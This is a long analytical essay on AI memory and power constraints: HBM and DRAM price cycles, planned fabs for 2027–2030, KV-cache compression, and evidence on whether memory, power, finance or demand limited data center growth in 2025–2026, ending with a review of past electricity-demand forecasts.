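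| Shortage | Main source of demand | What happened to prices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1994 | Windows PCs | Fell more than 60% |
| 2009–2010 | Smartphones and early cloud data centers | Fell about 46% by November 2010 |
| 2017–2018 | Cloud servers | Fell about 66%, from $8.20 in September 2018 to $2.80 in late 2019 |
| 2020–2021 | PCs and servers during the pandemic | Fell about 68%, from $4.10 in mid-2021 to $1.30 in September 2023 |

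The first two price falls are from Patel and colleagues. The last two are TrendForce's contract prices for a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip.

Prices fell so far partly because makers kept moving to denser processes during the downturns. Samsung's 1c process gets roughly 70% more bits from a wafer than its 1a process, so output can rise without more wafers. Denser processes now contribute less to gluts than they once did. Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM density has only doubled in the past decade, whereas it rose a hundredfold per decade when progress was fastest. They expect the present boom to be bigger and longer than earlier ones, which lasted only a year or two before prices turned. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of the memory market, but the slowdown in density is a good reason to expect a longer cycle.

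Panic buying made the last cycle worse. During the pandemic, buyers ordered two or three times what they needed, and makers could not tell real demand from hoarding. Lee Min-hee, an analyst at the South Korean brokerage BNK, thinks customers are stockpiling again. Infobae's *El exceso de stock bajará los precios de la memoria RAM* (2026) reports his estimate that DRAM demand will grow by 24% in 2026 and shipments by more than 38%. If demand and shipments were equal in 2025, customers would end 2026 with about six weeks of extra stock. Lee expects them to start using it up between the second and third quarters of 2027, which would reduce orders and lower prices.

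In late November 2026, TrendForce also forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. In a more pessimistic scenario, they would fall from the last quarter of 2027. However, analysts have predicted a peak in this market too early before, and prices are still rising. TrendForce put the increase for the fourth quarter of 2026 at 10–15%, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *AI Server Growth Demand Supports Q4 Memory Contract Price Uptrend*, which would be 46–75% a year if it continued.

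Much of TrendForce's reasoning concerns demand. It cites power limits, a likely shift in US policy against data centers after the midterm elections, tighter export controls, and doubts about whether Nvidia will keep financing smaller cloud companies. If these factors bring prices down, memory would be cheap in 2028 because the build-out had slowed.

The memory makers disagree. Digitec's *Trendforce* points out that some of the conflict is only apparent, because TrendForce forecasts prices for conventional DRAM while the makers talk about all memory, including HBM. But Micron expects supply to be much tighter in its fiscal 2028 than in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with prices falling across the board from January 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* reports that Acer's chairman has accused the makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect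 their margins. Acer buys memory for its computers, so it would benefit from lower prices.

### New plants from 2027 to 2030

The table combines the companies' stated opening dates with those in Digital Citizen's *Commodity DRAM Supply Could Fall Sharply in 2027 as HBM Demand Expands* and PC Gamer's *The three big players in computer memory are all building new factories*.

| Expected start | Plant |
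|---|---|
| February 2027 | SK hynix, first Yongin fab |
| 2027 | Micron, Singapore (for HBM) |
| Mid-2027 | Micron, first Idaho fab and Tongluo |
| July 2027 | Samsung, first fab at P5 |
| June 2028 | Samsung, Onyang (stacking only) |
| Mid-2028 | Micron, second Idaho fab and Japan |
| Second half of 2028 | SK hynix, second Yongin fab |
| 2029 | Samsung, second fab at P5 and a Yongin fab |
| 2030 | SK hynix, a further $13 billion plant |

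Samsung and SK hynix also plan to spend about 800 trillion won ($580 billion) on four fabs in southwestern Korea. In *Interview with Chris Miller*, Kim (2026) describes the goal as doubling memory capacity in five years.

Lee expects world DRAM production to rise by 50% in three years and to double in five. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* also puts capacity growth from 2026 to 2028 at 50% and says makers have moved their schedules forward by more than six months. But 50% over three years is about 14.5% a year, which produces a glut only if demand slows a great deal.

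HBM output can grow faster than total memory output if makers keep shifting wafers from phone and PC memory. Buyers of that memory are already cutting back. In *Memory Price Surge to Persist in 1Q26* (2025), TrendForce expected the cheapest smartphones to go back to 4 GB. Megaobzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже* reports that Samsung plans to raise its HBM shipments from 12 billion gigabits in 2026 to 20 billion in 2027, and SK hynix from 18 billion to 24 billion, a combined increase of 47%. (The article says gigabytes, but at $1.50 per gigabit that would mean sales of $360 billion in 2026, about ten times the whole HBM market in 2025.)

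Forty-four billion gigabits of HBM would be enough for about 19 million chips with 288 GB each. At 2.7 kilowatts per chip, the full-load figure for a GB200 rack including cooling, those chips would need about 52 GW. Epoch AI counted 30 GW for all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The estimate is rough because some packages fail, some designs carry more memory, and Megaobzor got the shipment plans second- or third-hand. Even if it is a third too high, the memory made in 2027 could supply more new chips than data centers can power that year. In that case, HBM would no longer be the limit, even though it would still be expensive and sold out.

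Falling prices for ordinary memory such as DDR5 should also increase HBM supply. High DDR5 prices have given makers a reason to hold wafers back from HBM, as TrendForce predicted in Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). If DDR5 prices fall in 2028 and HBM prices hold, makers will have a reason to move wafers to HBM instead. They will still need stacking lines to use the extra wafers, and Samsung's new ones at Onyang may not reach volume production until 2029. Those lines will also need enough dies to stack, as Castellano (2026) points out in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*.

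### Chinese memory

A former head of Samsung's chip business expects a surge of Chinese output to lower memory prices from late 2027 or early 2028, according to PC Gamer's *Former Samsung boss predicts the memory crisis could be over*. China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the fourth-largest DRAM maker, with about 10% of the market according to Báo Mới's *Khan hiếm chip nhớ nghiêm trọng tại Mỹ*.

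Very little of that output will be HBM that American AI companies can use. AI Frontiers describes CXMT as making second-generation HBM, while the three leaders, which control 97% of HBM wafer production, now ship HBM4. A TechInsights executive quoted in 박 (2026), *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*, expects most of CXMT's new capacity to go into ordinary DRAM for now. CXMT's existing capacity is already full. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* estimates that open access to the American market could in theory add over 25% to the world's supply of commodity DRAM, but thinks US buyers would get little of it because Chinese customers have already taken CXMT's output.

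The indirect effect could be larger. If CXMT wins more of the market for phone and PC memory, Samsung and SK hynix have less reason to make that memory and more reason to make HBM, even if no American company buys a Chinese chip. In the earlier example of an industry with 20 of its 100 wafers in HBM, moving five more to HBM would raise its output by 25%.

### Restraint and contracts

Memory makers' caution about another glut could keep supply tight. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) describes "deliberate capacity discipline", in which makers limit their output and let prices reflect scarcity. According to Tech4Gamers' *Memory Makers Expect Shortages To Last Only Until Late 2028*, Samsung internally projects that the boom will end in late 2028 and is unwilling to overbuild for it. A maker that expects a glut builds less, which makes the glut less likely and prolongs the shortage.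 In Gartner's *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, Masters (2026) expects new capacity to make no material difference to the balance of supply and demand before 2028, and DRAM to stay tight through 2030.

Contracts that commit memory output years ahead are a less convincing argument that the shortage will last, because they determine who gets the memory without reducing the total supply. A buyer with a take-or-pay contract and too few data centers will want to use the memory or resell it. Counterpoint Research sees a risk that the contracts hide double ordering.

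The current shortage could therefore be followed by overcapacity. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, published by CSIS in September, lists "the risk of future overcapacity" among the questions that AI demand raises, alongside shortages across industries. Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, reports a Beijing consultancy's forecast that the gap between supply and demand will narrow significantly in 2027 and that the market may pull back in 2029. Unless demand falls first, the HBM shortage is more likely to ease substantially in 2028 or 2029 than in 2027, given the dates of the new clean rooms and stacking lines.

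### Chips that use less HBM

Before a model writes its answer, it reads the prompt. The processor can work on thousands of prompt tokens at once, as in training, so the speed of very fast memory mostly goes unused during this stage of inference.

Nvidia designed a chip for it, the Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025. It has 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory used in gaming graphics cards. GDDR7 needs no vias or stacking, but it is several times slower than HBM. At 2 terabytes a second, a chip would take 50 milliseconds to read the 100 GB of weights in the earlier example, compared with 20 at HBM speeds, so an operator would still want HBM chips for writing the answer. The system also has to send the stored context from one chip to the other. GDDR7 is also scarce. According to Megaobzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года*, TrendForce finds that AI chips are the main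 source of demand for GDDR7 and that makers are limiting its production in favor of server memory.

Other chips avoid HBM by keeping the weights in SRAM, memory built into the logic die. Cerebras makes its WSE-3 processor from a whole TSMC wafer. The processor holds 44 GB of SRAM and can produce tokens much faster than a GPU. Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, spreads a model over many small chips. Its first-generation chips held 230 MB each, so storing 100 GB of weights would take about 435 of them.

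These designs have much less memory. If a wafer yielded enough dies for 25 GPUs with 288 GB each, those GPUs would have 7,200 GB in total, over 160 times the WSE-3's 44 GB. Twenty-two users with 2 GB contexts would fill the WSE-3, leaving no room for the model. SRAM chips also use advanced logic wafers, which TSMC expects to be in very tight supply into 2027. They suit customers who will pay for speed. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to take 750 MW of Cerebras capacity through 2028, a large order for Cerebras but only 2.5% of the 30 GW that Epoch counted worldwide.

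Operators can also move contexts out of HBM when nobody is using them. Suppose 500 people have conversations open, each with a 2 GB context, but the model is responding to only 50 of them at a given moment. Only those 50 contexts, or 100 GB, need to be in HBM, and the other 900 GB can be stored in ordinary DRAM or on flash drives. *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes this as standard practice, so operators already get part of the saving. The user waits a little longer when a conversation resumes. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, rewrite their contexts often enough to wear out flash, so operators move those contexts to DRAM.

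Using other memory in place of HBM can ease the shortage, though less than it would if GDDR7, server DRAM and flash were not also scarce. If HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, every gigabyte that moves from HBM to DDR5 frees two-thirds to three-quarters of the area it used. Customers can also move server modules to a new machine, which they can't do with HBM stacks, and Counterpoint Research notes that high prices are leading customers to reuse older data center DRAM.

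### Models that need less memory

A software change can reach every data center within months, long before a new fab opens. The simplest is to store numbers less precisely. A model with 100 billion weights takes 200 GB at 16 bits per weight, 100 GB at 8 bits and 50 GB at 4 bits, and the time to read the weights falls in proportion. The model loses some accuracy with each reduction, and few reductions are left below 4 bits.

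For long conversations, the stored context matters more than the weights. A model's attention mechanism, which relates each new token to earlier ones, is divided into parallel units called heads. In the original design, every head in every layer stores two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. The size of this cache per token is

bytes = 2 × layers × sets of keys and values × numbers per list × bytes per number

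Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and in each layer 128 heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number, so the model stores 516,096 bytes per token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reduced storage further in DeepSeek-V3. Each of the model's 61 layers stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model can recover what every head needs, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. That is 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, the figure DeepSeek gives in its 2025 paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*.

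| Design, at 16 bits per number | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 if each of its 128 heads stored its own key and value | 4.0 MB | 512 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with shared keys and values | 0.52 MB | 66 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 as released | 0.07 MB | 9 GB |

The compression makes DeepSeek-V3's cache 7.3 times smaller than it would be with Llama's method. This is a fairer measure than the 57-fold reduction from the uncompressed design, which large models had already stopped using. A server with 100 GB of free memory could hold one context of this length in the Llama design and 11 in DeepSeek's. The compression requires some extra arithmetic, which adds little time when the processor is already waiting for memory.

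A developer has to build this kind of attention into a model during training, but can shrink an existing model's cache by storing it at lower precision. *TurboQuant* (2025), a paper led by Amir Zandieh of Google, reports storing the cache at 3.5 bits per number without losing quality. That would reduce Llama's 66 GB to about 14 GB, if the result, which comes from much smaller models, holds for one this large. The two savings may not multiply, because a cache that DeepSeek's method has already compressed has less redundancy left to remove.

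Sparse models save more arithmetic than memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so it does far less arithmetic than an ordinary model of its size, but it still has to store all 671 billion. When it serves many users at once, their tokens use different parts of the model, so the chips read most of the weights at each step. Sparse attention, in which the model uses only a selection of earlier tokens, has a similar limit. It reduces how much of the cache the chips read, but usually not how much they have to store.

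### Longer contexts and more agents

Developers may use these savings for longer contexts and more agents instead of buying less memory. At DeepSeek's 70,272 bytes per token, a context of a million tokens takes up 70 GB, slightly more than the 66 GB that Llama's design needs for 128,000 tokens. Lengthening the context from 128,000 to a million tokens therefore uses up the entire gain from DeepSeek's compression. Agents also add to demand because one person can run many at once, each with its own context. TrendForce counts agents among the reasons that cloud companies bought more server memory in late 2026.

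Lee expects the opposite, that competition will make lighter models the norm and reduce demand for memory. Both can happen if lighter models take over routine questions and agents use the memory this frees. Demand for memory has kept growing through several years of better compression, which supports the view that developers use the memory they save.

But even if they do, HBM limits AI less than one would expect from the shortage. An operator that fits 11 long contexts where it once fit one gets much more work out of the same stacks, whether or not it orders more. The savings lower m, the memory needed for a given amount of useful work, just as more efficient chips lower p. The savings help most with the long answers and agent tasks for which HBM is scarcest, and less with the early stages of training.

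## What limited the build-out in 2025 and 2026

A shortage of power, memory, money or customers would each affect the market differently, so we can test rival claims about what limited the build-out against events in 2025 and 2026.

| If the limit is | Chips and buildings | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Chips wait in storage for buildings with power | Rents for powered sites rise |
| Memory | Powered buildings wait for chips | HBM prices jump and makers sell out |
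| Finance | Suppliers have chips and sites that nobody can pay for | Borrowing costs rise |
| Demand | Installed chips sit idle | The price of computing time falls |

Several of these signs can appear together.

### Chips without buildings

The best evidence for a power limit is still Satya Nadella's remark in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes him at greater length, blaming both power and "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". It suggests that a lack of power may also explain why Microsoft had slowed its data center construction earlier that year. But the slowdown could instead be why Microsoft had nowhere to plug in the chips, since a company that cuts back on construction early in the year may be short of buildings by the end of it, whatever the grid can supply.

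Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects and finance leases from July to September 2026, less than the $50 billion it had forecast, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that some companies that rent GPUs to Microsoft had delivered capacity late. Those companies could have been short of power, chips or money, so the delay is consistent with almost any of the hypotheses.

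About 75% of Microsoft's spending that quarter went on short-lived equipment such as GPUs, up from 50% a year earlier. This increase could mean that Microsoft had finished its buildings and was filling them with equipment. Higher memory prices would also raise the share, even if Microsoft bought no more chips, and Hood named memory and storage costs as one reason that spending would accelerate in the first half of 2027.

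Powered buildings with no chips in them would be evidence of a memory limit. There may be few of these even in a severe shortage, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A developer that knows its chips will be six months late can slow construction, and the shortage then looks like a construction delay.

### Prices

HBM prices did not jump until the contracts for 2027, for which Samsung has reportedly asked about three times the 2026 price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 for about $1.4 billion, or $200 a stack. If most were older 16 GB stacks, the price was about $1.56 per gigabit, close to the $1.50 or so that the newer HBM3E sold for in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the products differ and the Chinese buyers were rushing to beat new export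 controls.

The shortage appeared earlier in the price of ordinary memory. Alderson notes on his blog that the price of one retail DDR5 product rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. HBM makers sell under longer contracts, so HBM prices could lag a shortage by a year.

Epoch AI dates the memory bottleneck to 2025, after a packaging bottleneck that lasted from late 2024 to early 2025. Its evidence is that the four big US chip designers' share of HBM supply jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept climbing. But the share rose partly because export controls removed Chinese buyers. A better sign of scarcity is that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. They would have little reason to do so if they could pay to get the memory sooner some other way.

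Powered sites were valuable too. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled a 100 MW US data center in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. A one-year delay reduced the data center's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by about $550 million, while doubling electricity prices reduced it by $441 million. A Wall Street analyst told them that anyone with power for a GPU would find customers "whatever the power costs". The model estimates the loss from a delay of any cause, so it can't show whether power or chips would cause the delay.

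The leases behind Anthropic's expansion suggest that financing was a constraint alongside power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power that Fluidstack, a cloud company, will lease and supply to Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack signed for ten years, and the developer, TeraWulf, contributed the site and its power connection. TeraWulf gave Google rights to acquire its shares because Google had agreed to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack stopped paying. TeraWulf would have had less need to make that concession if power were the only scarce input, so lenders evidently wanted a guarantor as well as a power connection.

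### Finance and demand

Anthropic's plan was an unusually hard test of whether the build-out could be financed. The company announced a $50 billion investment in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the computing systems and their buildings, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply. The chip maker Broadcom backed $30 billion of this debt, most of it at 5.75% interest. Lenders supplied another $4.5 billion at 8.5%, without that backing and with a weaker claim on the assets. Epoch concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

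Credit has tightened since August 2026. In October, investors were demanding higher yields from CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, and the cost of insuring Meta's debt reached a record, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. In June, Epoch AI had projected that these five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

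The large companies are still expanding. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, up from just over $200 billion in 2026. Smaller cloud companies are more exposed to a shortage of capital, because they borrow at higher rates and have less cash from other businesses. The Information hosted a panel with executives from three of them, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, and introduced it by calling capital the primary bottleneck. That may well be true for these three companies, though they also gain if lenders think AI data centers lack capital rather than customers.

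Weak demand is the easiest limit on the build-out to rule out. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48% in the year to the third quarter, and Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had contracts for nearly $1.7 trillion of future cloud sales. Those contracts depend on customers who may be relying on their own future growth, so they are better evidence of demand in 2026 than in 2029.

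Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying customers faced outages and usage limits. The outages are stronger evidence of a compute shortage than the limits are. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that usage limits mostly apply to flat monthly subscriptions, under which a heavy user can cost the company more than he pays. A company would need such limits even if it had spare chips.

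### How fast the largest sites grew

Epoch AI estimates 30 GW for AI worldwide at the end of 2025, based on the number of chips sold. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a projection of about 21 GW for the same year. The gap shows how uncertain the world total is.

Individual sites are easier to measure because satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. Epoch AI has tracked the record for IT power at a single site, and lists the records it expects sites under construction to set.

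| Date | Largest site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| November 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 (expected) | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
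| January 2028 (expected) | Meta, Hyperion | 1,676 MW |
| March 2028 (expected) | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 (expected) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

The November figure comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could easily have 750 MW or 1,450 MW. An error of that size makes the ranking doubtful, but it is too small to account for a fourfold increase.

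Epoch fitted its ten-month doubling time to the records up to June 2026. The schedule after that is slower. The record for the largest site is scheduled to rise from 1,037 MW in October 2026, when Epoch expected that stage to open, to 2,263 MW in May 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 17 months. On the ten-month trend, it would reach about 3.8 GW by then.

Most of this slowdown probably comes from how Epoch compiles the list. The list includes a planned site only once construction has started, and developers have built some of the largest sites in under two years, so it may not yet include some that will open in 2028. The timing fits this explanation. If Colossus 2 reaches 1,531 MW in February 2027, the doubling time since August 2024 will be about 11 months, close to the trend. The doubling time is then expected to rise to about 26 months from February 2027 to May 2028, the period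 for which the list is least complete.

Epoch's June 2026 series for computing capacity showed no new record between July 2026 and October 2027, but by September its power series included an expansion of Colossus 2 in the middle of that gap.

Still, a 3.8 GW campus would be hard to build by May 2028 if nobody has started it by the end of 2026. The most likely outcome is somewhere between the schedule and the trend, which would be a mild slowdown at the largest sites. This need not slow total growth, since a company can build two 2 GW campuses instead of one 4 GW campus.

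### From memory to gigawatts

We can apply the formula N = min(P/p, M/m, W/w) to the whole world in 2025 by converting each input into gigawatts of running chips.

Epoch AI estimated that $31.6 billion of HBM was available for that year's chips. At $12 per gigabyte, that buys about 2.6 billion gigabytes. If 20% of it went into inventory or into packages that failed, the rest would be enough for 11 million chips with 192 GB each, the amount in a B200. At 2.7 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and power losses, those chips would need about 30 GW.

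Chip sales give a lower figure. Epoch AI's total is 30 GW. If it grew to 2.3 times its size in a year, as the record site did, it would have been 13 GW a year earlier, and companies would have bought 17 GW of chips during 2025.

Epoch AI's list of data centers, which dates each expansion at each site, gives a separate estimate of the power added in 2025. The expansions that year total about 4.5 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the list covers 44% of the world's AI compute, which suggests about 10 GW of new IT power worldwide, or 13 GW with cooling and losses.

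| 2025, worldwide | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that the HBM supply could support | 30 GW | 17–47 GW |
| Chips sold | 17 GW | 15–20 GW |
| New data center capacity | 13 GW | 10–18 GW |

The range for HBM covers prices of $10 to $15 per gigabyte, losses of 10–30%, and 60 to 85 gigabytes of memory per kilowatt. The range for chips sold covers yearly growth of two to three times. The range for data centers allows for a list that includes 35–55% of the world total and for cooling and losses that add 20–40%.

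The HBM estimate for 2025 is the least reliable of the three. It is also the highest, and the power estimate is the lowest. If accurate, these estimates would contradict the view that HBM was the bottleneck. But an average HBM price of $20 per gigabyte instead of $12 would lower the HBM estimate to about 18 GW, close to the estimate for chips sold. Companies may also have stored more memory for 2026 than the calculation allows for.

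Delays in shipping and installing chips could explain most of the gap between chips sold and new data center capacity. When sales more than double every year, more chips are in transit or awaiting installation at the end of a year than at the start. A three-month delay would account for about 3 GW of the 17 GW sold, leaving 14 GW, almost the same as the new capacity. The idle chips Nadella described were therefore probably a problem only at Microsoft and perhaps a few other companies, though the ranges also allow for a larger worldwide stockpile of several gigawatts.

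Grid demand gives a rough check on the data center estimate. S&P Global (2025) reported a forecast that data centers would draw 12.1 GW from Virginia's grid in 2025, up from 9.3 GW, and about 9.7 GW from the Texas grid, up from less than 8 GW. Those two states alone would add at least 4.5 GW. The figures include ordinary data centers and, in Texas, a lot of crypto mining, so they make 13 GW for AI worldwide plausible but don't confirm it.

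### China has the power but not the chips

China is close to a natural experiment because its developers have plenty of electricity, but US export controls restrict their access to advanced chips and HBM. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) reports an estimate by David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, that the country's reserve margin has never fallen below 80–100%. American grids typically have about 15%. If Fishman counts wind and solar at their rated output, the surplus China can rely on is smaller, but he adds that China could also run idle coal plants. Data centers use about 1.1% of China's electricity, compared with just over 4% in the United States, according to Columbia Business School.

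This surplus has not produced much computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so in total they will supply about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Epoch calls HBM the binding constraint on Huawei's production, so more HBM would let Huawei make more chips, but more electricity would not. Huawei's choice of products supports Epoch's view. Half of its 2026 chips would be the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory similar to that in phones. Huawei intends it for reading prompts, where memory speed matters least. Another 430,000 chips would use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and Epoch thinks Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000.

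The shortage is also visible at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million on 946 MW, so Horinger has 18% of the power but only 7% of the computing capacity, or about 40% as much per megawatt. A country with cheap, plentiful power can tolerate that inefficiency, but it needs far more chips to reach the same total.

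One building at Horinger seems to fit the memory hypothesis. Its structure was complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but Epoch did not judge it operational until May 2026. At other sites, Epoch usually allows about five months between a finished roof and operation. Huawei may have been waiting for chips, or just for cooling equipment. Racks in the surrounding district are reportedly only about 76% occupied, which could reflect either a chip shortage or weak demand.

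If the United States relaxed its export controls, the limit on China's computing power would ease quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article that argues for keeping the controls, estimates that exports of 3 million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would need about 5 GW of power, a small addition for a country whose electricity demand grows every year by more than Germany's total consumption.

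Epoch expects Chinese HBM production to grow enough by 2028, even under the current controls, that Huawei's weak processors will start to replace memory as the main constraint.

### Who was short of what

In Europe, the obstacle is more often the time it takes to get a site running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 42 months from approval to operation in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. European buyers can order the same chips as American buyers, yet the European Union had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, while the United States had about 75%. Delays in getting sites running explain only part of that gap, which also reflects where the largest AI companies are based.

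Within the United States, the main limit depends on the company. The five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They have the cash to reserve memory years ahead, so in a given month they are more likely to lack a powered building than memory. A smaller cloud company may have a site and customers but need a guarantor to borrow money for chips. For a developer waiting to connect to the grid in Texas, the main limit is the state's pause on approvals.

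Companies also rent capacity to each other, which evens out some of these differences. Anthropic was short of computing power in April 2026. By September, Epoch AI listed it as the only user of Colossus 1 and one of three users of Colossus 2, both built by its competitor xAI. xAI had evidently acquired chips and power faster than it found uses for them.

The most likely limit on the world's total supply of AI compute was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, memory and powered buildings almost equally for the rest of 2025, and memory in 2026. The evidence for packaging is fairly strong, because the four big designers were taking nearly all of TSMC's output until new lines opened. The judgment about the rest of 2025 is the weakest, because the estimates don't show whether memory or powered buildings were the tighter limit.

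The evidence that memory was the limit in 2026 is that buyers accepted much higher HBM prices for 2027, offered to pay for SK hynix's machines and considered chips with less memory, while the largest data centers kept growing at close to their earlier pace. That evidence would be weaker if missing power connections turned out to have caused the cloud companies' late deliveries, or if tighter credit began to leave finished chips unsold.

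## How forecasts of electricity demand and power shortage fared

Memory was probably a tighter limit than power in 2026, but some forecasters who expected power to run out first were close to right about how much power AI would need. An accurate demand forecast can accompany a wrong shortage forecast because a shortage also depends on supply. A demand forecast is an estimate of the power data centers would use if they could get it, and a supply forecast is an estimate of the power that plants and grids will deliver. A shortage forecast is a prediction that the gap between the two will keep chips switched off or stop companies from buying more.

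### How to score a forecast

We can score a forecast only against an outcome that measures the same quantity. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect US data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW. But data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they reserve, so the same forecast implies 148 GW of grid connections. The outcome is usually an estimate too. Epoch AI's figures for single sites have a wide enough margin of error that we can't call a forecast wrong for differing from them by 30%.

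When growth is fast, a small error in timing looks like a large error in quantity. If capacity doubles every year and a forecast of 10 GW for 2028 comes true in 2029, the forecast was only one year off but twice the actual 2028 figure. The error in years is usually more useful to someone planning a power plant.

A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a forecaster says that AI will stall at 50 GW in 2027 for lack of electricity, and it does stall at that level that year, but for lack of memory. Anyone who built power plants because of the forecast has wasted the money.

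Some forecasts can't be scored yet because their target date hasn't arrived, though we can check whether events are on the path they imply. Others may never be scorable. A conditional forecast such as "AI could need 100 GW if trends continue" isn't proved false if the trends stop. Forecasts of shortage are hard to score because electricity meters don't record unmet demand, and because a warning can lead developers to order generators that prevent the shortage.

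In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton recommends three main references for data center electricity use: the Berkeley reports, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities. They are not fully independent, because the IEA extended Berkeley's method to the whole world. For AI alone, the best data on actual outcomes come from Epoch AI's counts of chips and sites.

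### Three forecasts that were too high

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that computers and the internet could account for half of US electricity use within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley checked the underlying estimate device by device and found that it overstated the internet's electricity use at the time by about a factor of eight. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, attributes the claim to the coal industry and gives its target date as 2020. The forecast was wrong for either date, since Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used only 4.7% of US electricity even in 2024. Adding home and office computers would not bring the total close to half.

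Lovins, a physicist who has long argued for energy efficiency, says the claim helped persuade investors to build hundreds of unneeded power plants. That probably overstates the forecast's influence, since deregulation and cheap gas were also encouraging new plants. Mills later became head of the National Center for Energy Analytics, which now expects AI to require a large increase in US gas production. His mistake in 1999 doesn't show that the new forecast is wrong.

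The US Environmental Protection Agency made a more careful projection in 2007. It estimated that data centers had used about 61 TWh in 2006 and would use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. Koomey later put their use in 2010 at 67 to 86 TWh, and Smith and colleagues collected estimates that it was still only 60 to 80 TWh around 2017. Koomey attributed part of the shortfall to the 2008 recession, which slowed server sales, and part to virtualization, which lets one server do the work of several. The agency's scenarios with better efficiency came closer to actual use.

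In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that data centers worldwide would use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, with a best case of about 1,100 TWh. In 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* that data centers used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, although the computing work they did grew about 6.5-fold over the same period.

All three forecasts extended the growth in computing and allowed too little for the fall in energy per computation. Electricity use is the amount of computing multiplied by the energy each unit takes:

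E = C × e

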